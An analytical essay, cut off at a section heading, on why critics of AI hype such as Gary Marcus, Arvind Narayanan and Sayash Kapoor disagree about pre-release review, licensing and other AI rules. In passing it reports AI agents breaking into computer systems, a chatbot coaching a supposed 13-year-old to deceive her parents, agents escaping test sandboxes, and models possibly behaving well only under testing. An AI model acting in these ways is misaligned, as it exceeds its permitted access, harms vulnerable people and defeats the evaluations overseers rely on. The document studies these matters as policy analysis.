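# Why writers who call AI overhyped disagree about regulating it

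## The writers, their claims about AI and the rules in dispute

Critics of AI hype argue that companies, investors and journalists overstate what AI can do, how reliable it is, how soon it will change ordinary life, or how much anyone knows about its future. These critics disagree about what governments should do about AI. Some of the best-known want an authority to examine AI models before the public can use them. Others oppose laws that limit who may build the models, partly because they think the technology is less extraordinary than its makers believe.

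Critics of AI hype took different positions on regulation within a month of each other in 2023. On 16 May, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the methods behind systems like ChatGPT, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate's Judiciary Committee. The other witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. In the hearing record, which Hendrix (2023) published as *Transcript*, Marcus tells the senators that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full breadth of human mental ability, is not close "despite all of the media hype". He also asks them to let independent scientists test new systems before companies release them widely. On 10 June, two other critics of hype opposed a related proposal, government permits for building advanced models. In *Licensing is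 neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan rejected such permits, which they thought would be impossible to enforce and would mainly help the companies already in the lead.

Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who studied how people acquire language and later founded AI companies. He writes the newsletter *Marcus on AI*. In his book *Taming Silicon Valley*, he argued, among other things, that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause. Since the hearing, he has not softened his view of the industry's promises to police itself. He told PBS NewsHour that self-regulation was "not enough" in *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026).

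Arvind Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton and directs its Center for Information Technology Policy. Sayash Kapoor, a former software engineer at Facebook, was his doctoral student when Matsakis (2023) profiled the pair in *The Princeton researchers calling out 'AI snake oil'*. The phrase comes from slides Narayanan put online in 2019, in which he wrote that much of what companies sold as AI "does not and cannot work", according to VentureBeat's *Princeton University AI Snake Oil professors say generative AI hype has spiraled*. A newsletter followed, and then a book, *AI Snake Oil*, which Princeton University Press published on 24 September 2024, according to Hendrix's (2024) interview with both men, also titled *AI Snake Oil*.

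In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*. In September they renamed their newsletter after it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the essay had become the most influential thing either had done, and that they were turning from the present effects of AI to its medium-term future.

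The word "normal" has misled many readers. The essay counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies and denies that the word makes light of AI's impact. It uses the word to oppose treating AI as a separate species that will decide its own future. The 2025 guide added that normal does not mean mundane or predictable, and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title if it had made the point clearly enough. By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) had gone further. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* announced a new research organisation and described advanced AI as a transformative technology whose capabilities they expect to keep improving quickly. Anyone who says these writers call AI overhyped therefore has to specify which claim about AI they are supposed to consider exaggerated.

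### Four claims inside one word

Writers who call AI overhyped make at least four different claims. They may mean that AI models cannot do what their promoters say, that the models can do it but not dependably, that they will take a long time to change society however good they become, or that forecasts of their benefits or dangers lack evidence. These claims are independent of one another. For example, a model that drafts a sound contract nine times in ten is capable but unreliable. Even if its makers made it reliable, law firms might still need twenty years to reorganise their work around it, and nobody could have predicted from its score on a law exam how much the firms would gain.

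Claims about capability are the easiest to state and the quickest to go out of date. In May 2023 Marcus predicted that in twenty years people would look back on the systems of 2023 as poor at planning and limited in reasoning. He suggested that AGI might take fifty years, but said that nobody knew. Narayanan's 2019 slides criticized a different kind of AI from today's chatbots. Much of his and Kapoor's criticism has been of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as scores for criminal risk or child maltreatment, and flaws in that software are little evidence about language models. Their November 2026 claim about capability is much narrower. Kapoor and colleagues see rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, and a widening gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting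 papers without hesitation.

Marcus relies most heavily on the claim that AI systems are unreliable. At the hearing he spoke of the "inherent unreliability" of current systems and described how a chatbot had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment, citing a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) still finds the systems poor at following instructions. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar claim about a "capability-reliability gap", and one of their examples shows how such a gap can go unnoticed. Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results depended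 partly on diagnoses physicians had already made. That information did not yet exist when hospitals needed the prediction.

Narayanan and Kapoor's most distinctive claim is about diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use after its invention. They separate inventing new AI methods from building products, and both from adoption, and they expect economic and social transformation to take decades because people and organisations change slowly. They compare AI to electricity, which did little for factories for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, until owners redesigned buildings, workflows and jobs around the production line. For AI, they cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, though this use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The survey is now more than two years old, so it cannot show how fast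 people are adopting AI today. Their argument depends more on the historical comparison, which holds only if AI resembles electricity in the relevant way. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan allows that it might not, calling the framework correct unless there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of building better AI.

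Marcus, by contrast, told the senators that AI was already changing things faster than almost any technology in history, and he recalled how slowly lawmakers had acted on social media. Sceptics therefore gave Congress and the public nearly opposite accounts of how much time there is to act. If the benefits and harms of AI arise when people deploy it, and deployment is gradual, as Narayanan and Kapoor hold, then policymakers have many later chances to intervene and less reason to worry about the speed of invention.

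All three also criticize the evidence behind AI forecasts, though not the same forecasts. In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor criticize the tests behind many predictions. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam rewards recall of subject matter, at which language models excel, and is a poor measure of the ability to practice law. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. The question defined parity by exam answers in mathematics, physics and computer science, so even a correct forecast would not show whether machines can replace professionals.

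Marcus's criticism of AI is mainly financial. He suggested in August 2023 that generative AI might prove a financial dud, and in November 2026 he pointed to missing profits, studies showing poor returns for companies that buy AI, and falling share prices. He also conceded that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. Share prices reflect what investors expect to earn, which is weak evidence of what a model can do, because a very capable model can lose money if competitors sell equally good ones. His position on AI's dangers is harder to classify. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) accepts that AI companies may be exaggerating the risks and does not worry much about human extinction, yet he calls for a boycott because he thinks there are real risks and no plan for dealing with them.

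### AI in late 2026

AI systems are now far stronger than those Marcus testified about, especially on tasks whose results are easy to check. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a November 2026 report indicating that AI had dramatically sped up Anthropic's own AI development, and similar though less striking evidence published by OpenAI. Stanford researchers found that almost half of the documented weaknesses of language models had disappeared, on average 16 months after a scientific paper first described them, as Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. The newest models hardly ever invent references, a fault similar to the one in Marcus's story of the law professor, but three weaknesses have worsened, including the tendency to flatter users. A sceptical remark from 2019 or 2023 may therefore be out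 of date even if it was correct at the time.

### The rules in dispute

Most of the proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Under approval before release, a company may not deploy a model or product until an authority accepts evidence of its safety. Marcus compared his version to a clinical trial. Under licensing, only an organisation with a government permit may build or release certain models, and the government can revoke the permit. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* quotes Altman asking Congress for an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Lawmakers can combine the two rules, as Altman did in his testimony, but licensing, unlike approval, can stop a newcomer whose model would have passed the safety test.

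Nonproliferation is the broader strategy of limiting risk by restricting who can build, obtain or use powerful AI, as is done with nuclear weapons. Licensing is one way to do this. Another would be to ban open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter them. A third would be surveillance of data centres, which would require operators to report customers who use very large amounts of computing power.

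Transparency duties require companies to disclose information such as test results and known risks, and audit duties require them to let outsiders check. Neither has to delay a release. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the 2023 hearing, wanted companies to test their systems, publish the risks they found and give independent researchers access. California's proposals of November 2026 are stronger and include independent monitors for AI labs and a provision for emergency shutdowns.

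Liability is the legal duty to pay for damage that one's product or conduct causes. Courts impose it after the harm, though fear of a lawsuit may make a company careful beforehand. At the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley asked Marcus why Congress should not simply let injured people sue. Marcus answered that lawsuits can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps, so a country needs both liability and regulation, as it has in aviation. Marcus (2026) stands by that answer in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*.

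Resilience spending funds society's capacity to withstand, adapt to and recover from harm, whatever its source. For example, it can pay for faster repair of vulnerable software, which helps against both human and AI attackers. It does not restrict what AI developers can build.

A temporary pause halts some kind of AI development for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called in an open letter for a six-month pause on training any model larger than GPT-4. A permanent ban stays in force unless a new law lifts it.

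### Why "for" and "against" regulation will not do

Kapoor and Narayanan, of Princeton, support some regulation of AI, although the events of 2023 can give the impression that Marcus is for regulation and they are against it. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, warns against picturing the wider argument as a clash between two sides, and the warning fits these three writers. Eleven days after their essay against licensing, Kapoor and Narayanan published "Three Ideas for Regulating Generative AI", their part of a Stanford and Princeton team's advice to the federal government. Five days later they argued that generative AI companies must publish transparency reports. Both posts are in the policy archive of AI Snake Oil, along with the licensing essay. In their 2025 essay they wrote of new and highly consequential uses of AI that "we can and must regulate them", and gave the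 trading curbs that followed the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010 as a good example. They also count existing rules, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices, among the reasons AI spreads slowly where errors are dangerous, so their prediction of slow change assumes a good deal of regulation.

They resist extraordinary government interventions in AI. Their *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks the dangers of AI justify "extraordinary" measures. Downes (2026) quotes the features they use to identify such an intervention: it restricts activity because of anticipated rather than demonstrated harms, limits the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal processes of government.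 Licensing every builder of a large model has at least the first two features, while requiring builders to publish test results hardly has either.

Marcus also opposes some restrictions on AI. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to pause AI development and to ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposed the bill. He could accept a temporary pause, even one of several years, and he repeated his call for an AI agency, but he thought a permanent American ban was too broad and sure to leave the country behind. He also complained that the bill focused on hypothetical future risks at the expense of present ones, which is close to the first objection Narayanan and Kapoor raise against extraordinary measures. He preferred a condition drafted by Anthony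 Aguirre, under which developers could build systems of greater combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing a capable independent authority, with high assurance, that they can keep them under control. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with him here, because such a rule requires developers to prove a system safe before it exists, without anyone having to show that it has caused harm.

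## Unreliability as a reason for safety review before release

Gary Marcus argues for government oversight because language models are unreliable. They make mistakes that nobody can predict, and companies and governments give the models more power and access anyway. The people harmed by the mistakes often never agreed to the risk. Marcus concludes that an independent body should test the models before companies release them widely.

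The argument depends on AI being less reliable than its promoters say, but capable enough that people give it important work. In his September 2026 call for a boycott, Marcus wrote that the trouble with current machines is not that they are "too smart" but that they are "too unreliable". He compared them to a bull in a china shop, as he had for four years. A bull can break the china without being clever if it is strong, hard to steer and inside the shop. Much of Marcus's complaint is about the people who keep releasing these systems.

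Progress in capability therefore does not refute him, and it can make matters worse if people stop checking a model's work because it usually succeeds. Suppose a company uses an AI system that errs once in a hundred tasks, and its staff check every result and catch nearly all the errors. The company then buys a system that errs once in a thousand tasks and lays off the checkers. More errors now reach customers, even though the system makes a tenth as many per task.

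There was evidence in 2026 that people were giving AI systems access that the systems then misused. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reported a string of incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, broke into computer systems, including those of several federal agencies. It is less clear that these incidents show unreliability in Marcus's sense. He would count an agent that breaks into a government computer as unreliable because it failed to stay within its limits, but it has also done something difficult. A more accurate agent would be safer if the break-in resulted from misread instructions, but a more capable one might break in more often if doing so was an effective way to finish the job. In that second case the agent is both unreliable and too smart, and Marcus draws too sharp a contrast between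 the two.

His appeal to consent is also incomplete. People live with risks from strangers' cars and from power stations without having individually agreed to them, and few would call every such risk an injustice. Missing consent matters more when the possible harm is large and the victim can neither avoid it nor obtain compensation. The argument is therefore stronger for agents, which can break into strangers' computers, and for tools that flood the public with falsehoods, than for a chatbot that gives bad advice to an adult user, who can stop using it.

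### What Marcus asked for in 2023

At the Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to name two or three reforms they would make if they had the power. According to the transcript that Hendrix published, Marcus asked for a safety review before widespread deployment, like the one the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conducts for medicines. He also asked for an agency that would keep monitoring systems after release and could recall them, and for funding for AI safety research.

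A month later, Marcus (2023) gave the details in *Replies to Senate Queries*. A company would have to submit a safety case before deploying a new system on a large scale. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use. Outside experts would evaluate the case and could demand more data or further safeguards. Researchers running a small trial would have to do little more than register. After release, auditors would look for problems such as bias and medical misinformation, and the government would compel companies to cooperate. Marcus suggested the FDA's structure as a starting point, with a commissioner and directors for different kinds of AI or different dangers, such as cybercrime and market manipulation. He expected similar questions about driverless cars and fleets of robots.

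Besides reviewing products, the national agency Marcus wanted would scan new technology for opportunities and risks, coordinate existing agencies and find harms that no current law covers. A global agency would coordinate policy between countries. The research money would go to AI that can reason about human values, because he considered generative AI a poor foundation for such reasoning. Because Marcus doubts that developers can make language models trustworthy by testing and patching them, he wants the government to pay for alternatives while a regulator holds back the worst current models.

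Marcus's written answers also call for licensing, three days after Kapoor and Narayanan had published their essay against it. They disagreed less than the word "licensing" suggests. Marcus wanted licences and watermarks (hidden marks that identify a system's output) so that investigators could trace harm to its source. Such a licence resembles a car's number plate and need not limit who may build a model, whereas the permits that Kapoor and Narayanan rejected would. His safety review could still keep a product off the market, and a small firm might find a safety case expensive to prepare.

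Marcus argued that scrutiny should increase with the scale of deployment. This fits his low opinion of the technology, because a mediocre chatbot with a hundred million users can mislead more people than a brilliant one in a laboratory. One example in his written answers was a system that its maker had offered to millions of children. When a tester posed as a 13-year-old girl, the system explained how she could deceive her parents about travelling with a 31-year-old man. People can think that someone should have caught this before release without accepting any theory of superintelligence.

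### From review before release to a pause

By September 2026 Marcus said he had lost faith in the government. He recalled that the senators of 2023 had really seemed to want to do something, but that nothing substantial had come to a vote. Legislators in the United States had drafted 1,200 AI bills, according to the headline of a commentary that he and two co-authors published in May 2026, listed on Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page.

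On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to a post that Marcus reproduced, violators would face 20 years in prison. Marcus objected to a permanent ban and thought the bill was naive about how hard it is to compare AI's abilities with people's. GPT-4's score on the bar exam illustrates that difficulty. A court would have to decide which tasks make up "human cognitive performance" before it could tell whether anyone had broken the law.

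Anthony Aguirre's condition, which Marcus preferred, has the same difficulty. Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would let developers continue freely with narrow tools, and with systems well below the current frontier in programming, cyber and autonomous abilities. To decide which other systems need proof of control first, somebody would have to measure intelligence, generality and autonomy, and then decide how to combine the measurements. Marcus liked the condition because it gives companies a reason to do the research. They could get past Aguirre's barrier by meeting the standard, whereas only another act of Congress could undo a permanent ban.

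Six days later Marcus called for a public boycott of generative AI and a pause on building, "or at least deploying", what he called incorrigible AI. AI safety researchers usually call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Marcus uses "incorrigible" more broadly, for any AI that people cannot trust or align with human values. He would lift the pause once the companies had fixed their problems. He answered the objection that China would continue anyway by saying it was time to make a deal with China.

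His two September positions are not fully consistent. On 3 September he complained that the Sanders-Casar bill focused too much on hypothetical risks. On 9 September he justified a pause by citing dangers that included AI-generated pathogens, wars that disinformation starts or escalates, and attacks that destroy critical infrastructure. He puts little weight on human extinction, but these catastrophes are also forecasts. A temporary measure does less damage than a permanent one if the forecast is wrong, which is a good reason to prefer a pause to the bill, but it does not make the evidence less hypothetical.

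Aguirre's rule also fits Marcus's diagnosis less well than Marcus's own 2023 proposal does. If the fault is unreliability, an error-prone, mediocre system with access to a hospital's records deserves more scrutiny than a reliable and highly capable one. Aguirre's wording would restrict the highly capable system and let developers build the mediocre one freely. His rule makes sense as a precaution against the worst failures, since a more capable and independent system can do more damage when it fails. A government could adopt both rules, but unreliability alone supports only a review based on how many people a system affects and what it can do to them.

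Marcus presented the boycott as a last resort because he doubted that the government would act. It is a blunt way to deal with missing consent, since only users can boycott and much of the harm he fears would fall on everybody else. A boycott protects non-users only if the companies lose enough money or reputation to change what they do.

A meeting between AI executives and President Trump on 29 September produced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's name for AI of every kind. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) described the accord as a series of voluntary steps that largely lets the companies police themselves. Trump said that day that the country must not lose its lead over China, according to PBS NewsHour. Marcus criticised self-regulation on the same programme and again on 5 October, when he warned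 that AI would cause deaths and that self-policing left infrastructure vulnerable, according to *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026).

The objection to self-policing is that the company that profits from a release also decides whether the product is safe enough. The accord has since gained some outside checks. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Auditors bring the accord closer to what Marcus requested in 2023, but the companies hire them, and because the agreement is voluntary, an auditor who finds a serious fault has no legal power to stop a release.

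New York's city council took up the same problem on 5 October, hearing from former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and from representatives of four companies, who said they focused on safety. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic engineer, told the council that the firms build first and repair later, which he considered acceptable for a photo-sharing app but not for AI. Izaguirre also quotes his view that humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction. Marcus thinks extinction very unlikely. Despite this disagreement, both men want outsiders to supervise the companies, because neither trusts a developer to judge its own work.

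### Reviewing models or reviewing uses

How reliable a system needs to be depends on the job. A model that invents one reference in a thousand may be good enough for brainstorming but unacceptable for court filings. Somebody could therefore accept everything Marcus says about mistakes and conclude that governments should examine hospital software, legal tools and hiring systems, but not the general models they are built on. Regulators who know a field already do some of this. Unlike a reviewer of medical software, who knows the harm a missed case of sepsis does, a reviewer of a general model has to guess what people will do with it.

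Reviewing AI systems by use leaves some gaps, however. The chatbot that advised a supposed thirteen-year-old had no declared purpose that would have put it under a specialist regulator's review. People use the same mass-market assistant for medical and legal questions, homework and companionship. An AI agent with open access to the internet is even harder to assign to one regulator, because its next task may fall under another.

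Reviewers may also lack the information they need. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, examined Marcus's proposal and similar ones with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They point out that the company that deploys a model is often not the one that developed it. The deployer may lack the expertise and money for rigorous tests and, above all, access to information that the developer keeps secret. A regulator that examines only the finished hospital product may end up asking the hospital's supplier questions that only the developer can answer. A fault in one widely used model can also appear in hundreds of products, and each reviewer would have to discover it separately.

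These gaps justify narrower rules than a general veto over new models. A law could require developers to report their test results and known faults, leave decisions about medical or legal uses to the authorities in those fields, and require approval before release only for mass-market assistants and agents with wide access. This would resemble Marcus's 2023 scheme, under which large-scale deployments would face heavy scrutiny and small research projects would only need to register.

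Marcus's 2026 proposals also cover the building of models. He needs another premise for this, because an unreliable model usually does no harm until someone deploys it. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that AI might be an exception because thieves can steal a model's trained parameters before release, whereas people are unlikely to seize a failed drug and put it to another use. They ask whether a regulator should therefore have to approve large training runs. An agent that escapes from its test environment would raise the same concern. Both are dangers of powerful systems, so the more weight Marcus gives them, the less he can rely on the ordinary mistakes of mediocre systems to make his case.

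### What a drug-style trial would measure

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto. The regulator makes a firm test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. Each part strengthens the other. A firm that needs permission tests more and follows the regulator's methods more closely. It also has reason to behave well because it will need approval again for its next product. Marcus's proposal has both parts, while a law that only requires companies to publish test results lacks the veto that would push them to test well.

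This arrangement suits medicine mainly because of the nature of drugs and how they are tested, rather than the law's wording. The product is a particular molecule, and the regulator knows which firm is responsible for it. Doctors know many of the ways a drug can do harm, such as damaging the liver, and how to detect them. Trials are large enough to estimate how often the harm occurs. An AI model is less fixed than a molecule, because developers and customers can retrain it on new data or connect it to new tools. Either change can alter its risks, so a regulator has to decide when an approved model has become a new one. Reports of harm are also harder to combine, because people who used differently modified versions of a model may not have had experiences as comparable as those of patients who took the same pill.

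For one defined task, a trial of AI could still work much like a drug trial. Investigators could give some wards, but not others, a model that summarises medical records, agree in advance what counts as a dangerous omission, and compare the model's summaries with those doctors write. This would measure the kind of unreliability Marcus described to the Senate.

Rarer failures are harder to rule out by testing. Suppose testers run a system *n* times and see no failures. If the runs are independent and each has a probability *p* of failing, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, testers can rule out any *p* that would make this chance less than 5%, which leaves *p* below about 3/*n*. Three thousand runs without a failure therefore show that the system fails less than about once in a thousand runs. Showing that it fails less than once in a million takes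 about three million. Even at one failure in a million, a system that a hundred million people each use once a day would fail about a hundred times a day.

Software has an advantage here because testers can run a model millions of times, while no drug company can enrol millions of patients. But the calculation holds only if the test runs resemble real use, and they may not, for several reasons that more runs would not fix. People who want to misuse a model search for the requests that break it. The test questions may have been in the model's training data. Carpenter and Ezell also cite research suggesting that training might encourage advanced models to behave well in tests and differently after deployment.

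Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, is better at anticipating hostile users. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that financial regulators use to see whether a bank would survive a crisis. Regulators ran stress tests before 2008 but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices, and red teams likewise mostly find the dangers they have already thought of.

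Drug regulators also weigh benefits. Since 1962 American law has required drug makers to prove that a medicine works, and Marcus likewise wants his agency to balance risks against benefits. The benefit of a cancer drug is fairly clear, but a chatbot may help one person write a letter and another avoid a doctor, so regulators would have to decide whose benefit counts and what alternative to compare it with.

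Carpenter and Ezell identify two main obstacles to approval of frontier models. The rules on testing, development and deployment are hard to enforce and, perhaps more importantly, there are no established indicators of catastrophic risk. The second obstacle weakens Marcus's 2026 position more than his 2023 position, because bias and false medical advice are common enough to count, but there is no series of wars started by AI-generated disinformation from which to calculate a rate. When Marcus shifted from everyday errors to catastrophes, he raised the stakes of his argument but also moved it further from the conditions that make drug trials informative.

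Enforcement is a problem even for the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the agency approved in 2008. By 2013 the companies had completed 26 of the 85 post-approval studies they had promised, or 31%. An AI agency would depend heavily on such follow-up, because people discover new uses and new faults after release. It would also need a large staff. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and far fewer people supervised AI developers when Carpenter and Ezell wrote. Regulators might be able to detect secret training of a very large model, because it takes huge amounts of computing power, but a developer could move to a country with weaker rules.

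Carpenter and Ezell say explicitly that none of this proves approval cannot work. The FDA did not begin with its present powers. A 1906 law allowed the federal government to inspect drugs and remove them from the market after sale. Review before sale began in the 1930s, following particular crises and advances in pharmacology and statistics. AI regulation could develop in a similar way, starting with registration and incident reports and adding a veto once tests are reliable enough to justify one.

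Advocates of gradual learning acknowledge that the first serious lesson might come from a disaster that is hard to reverse. How much this matters depends on the harm. False medical advice causes many separate injuries, and a regulator can learn from them while it builds better tests. An attack that disables a power grid would do much more damage before a regulator could learn from it. Marcus has a good case for immediate review of mass-market products, because tests can already find their common faults. His case for holding back future models has to rely on the size of the possible harm, because no existing trial can measure how likely that harm is.

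### Deterministic software also fails

Marcus's technical remedy is to return to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. He writes that classical, deterministic AI follows instructions reliably and "does not get us into trouble". As evidence, he says that search engines, recommendation engines and route planners have never hacked a website on their own or escaped from a sandbox, the closed environment in which engineers test software. That may well be true, but hacking and escaping are only two of many kinds of trouble.

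Boeing's 737 MAX had flight-control software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single faulty sensor indicated that the plane was about to stall. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012 after it accidentally reactivated old code. In Britain, faults in the Post Office's accounting software, Horizon, showed shortfalls that did not exist, and courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on its figures. All these programs followed their rules. Epic's failed sepsis tool was also far simpler than a chatbot, and consistency would not have helped it, because a score can be consistently wrong.

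One of Marcus's examples of harmless AI, the recommendation engine, is doubtful. In his 2023 answers, he listed GPS routing and traditional search engines as kinds of AI that pose no particular threat to teenagers, and in 2026 he added recommendation engines to the harmless kinds. But recommendation engines choose much of what people see on social media, the technology he had cited to the Senate as a case of lawmakers acting too slowly. Many of them also learn from data, so they are hardly classical programs whose programmers wrote out every rule.

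Determinism is also the wrong name for the property Marcus wants, which is that engineers can work out in advance how a system will behave on inputs they have not tried. A developer can set a language model to give the same answer whenever it receives the same prompt. The model will then repeat its mistakes, and a slightly different prompt may still produce a surprising answer.

His comparison still makes a sound point. When a rule-based program fails, engineers can usually reproduce the fault, trace it to a line of code and fix it. The program can also take only the actions its programmers gave it. A language model with internet access can combine ordinary actions into a sequence nobody planned, and its developers may be unable to explain why. That is a reason to scrutinize such agents more closely, but not to exempt other software. A regulator that examined only probabilistic systems would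 have missed Horizon, which was deterministic.

The 737 MAX is also awkward for Marcus because it had passed a safety review before it carried passengers. The US aviation authority certified the aircraft but had left much of the checking to Boeing. Approval before release can give the public unjustified confidence in a product. The episode supports Marcus's demand that evaluators be independent of the company, and it weakens any suggestion that a review is enough by itself.

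### The federal bills of December 2026

Congress now has proposals that resemble what Marcus asked for in 2023, although none is law. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, compared the three main proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. All three go well beyond the White House accord, under which a company can legally ignore an auditor.

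Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which makes it the proposal closest to how medicines are regulated. It would face all the difficulties that Carpenter and Ezell describe, beginning with deciding what officials should measure. It differs from Marcus's original plan mainly in what triggers the review. Marcus wanted heavier scrutiny for widely deployed systems, and a rule for advanced models could overlook an older, error-prone system that millions of people use.

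Representative Lori Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The government could still stop a dangerous model, but developers would know less beforehand about what they had to prove. This falls short of what Marcus wants, which is for the company to make the case for safety and outside experts to judge it. A critic who doubts that anyone can yet write good standards may prefer the bill without them, because that leaves time for the tests to improve.

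The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, addresses a different part of his complaint. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which would help with the secrecy that Carpenter and Ezell consider an obstacle to good review. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, who never agreed to the risk. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow, a milder measure than the pause that Marcus now supports.

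All three bills would put the regulator in a department that answers to the president, so any veto it held might not be independent of the White House. Marcus did not object to a government agency in 2023, but in September 2026 he described the White House as technically naive and too close to OpenAI, and criticised it for allowing the release of the company's GPT-6 Astra model without public comment. The SAFE AI Act would also be too slow for anyone who wants a pause now. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the summer of 2028.

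## Easy copying as a reason against licensing, and resilience as the alternative

All three federal bills rely on the government's ability to find the developer of a dangerous model and stop its release. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that this would protect anyone for long, because other developers soon build models nearly as good and some publish the trained parameters. They first made this argument in a June 2023 essay, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, extended it in *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025, and defended it in a 2026 reply to Derek Thompson.

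Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the knowledge needed to build powerful models is already public, so a government that wants to keep some capability out of the wrong hands has to watch more and more people every year. Its rules also leave the technology with a few companies, and a country that relies on them has little other protection when a model leaks. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather spend the effort on resilience, meaning defences that work whoever has the model. Their argument depends on AI being easy to copy, and it would apply equally to a very powerful AI.

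### Cheaper training and tighter enforcement

Criminals and hostile governments can train a model without applying for a licence. The usual proposal for catching them is to monitor data centres, which can work as long as training takes a vast amount of computing. But training a model to any given level of ability keeps getting cheaper as engineers improve the algorithms and manufacturers sell faster chips, so the regulator has to inspect smaller customers in more countries.

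The 2023 essay's example was Falcon, then one of the most capable open models. Its developers trained it on 384 Nvidia chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the rental prices the essay gives, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour, that comes to about $0.8 million to $2.3 million. Kapoor and Narayanan put the cost below $1 million because bulk buyers pay less. However, Falcon was much weaker than GPT-4, so the example showed that decent models were cheap to train in 2023 but not that the best ones were.

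How long licensing works depends on how fast training costs fall. Suppose a model with some dangerous ability costs *C* to train today, and this cost shrinks by a factor of *f* each year. If the regulator loses track of developers once the cost falls to *B*, licensing works for ln(*C*/*B*)/ln(*f*) years. Kapoor and Narayanan mention image recognition, where the cost of training a model to the same performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which makes *f* about 1.7. At that rate, a $100 million model would take eight and a half years to become a $1 million model. If costs fell tenfold every year, it would take two years. In 2023 they expected licensing to buy "a few years of time" at most. That estimate is reasonable given such numbers, but a government could do a lot in a few years.

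By 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan had cut their estimate to a few months. In the reply to Thompson, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published, they write that hostile states can match the best models in that time, and that open-weight models and paid online access give everyone almost the same capabilities. To prevent this, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, and even online access to closed ones, and decide which models companies could release. Kapoor and Narayanan ask advocates of such rules where they would stop, and whether they would require approval for every new model or keep researchers from moving between countries. Unless advocates can name a limit, the two expect the demands to grow as the models improve.

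A regulator could avoid some of this escalation by licensing only the largest training runs of the day and raising the threshold as computers improve. It would then have only a handful of companies to watch, even in ten years, but it would give up control of each capability once the frontier moved past it. If it instead fixed the threshold at a certain level of ability, it would keep control of that ability for longer but have to police more developers every year. A proposal that promises both easy enforcement and lasting control does not answer Kapoor and Narayanan's objection.

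### What happens when few companies build the models

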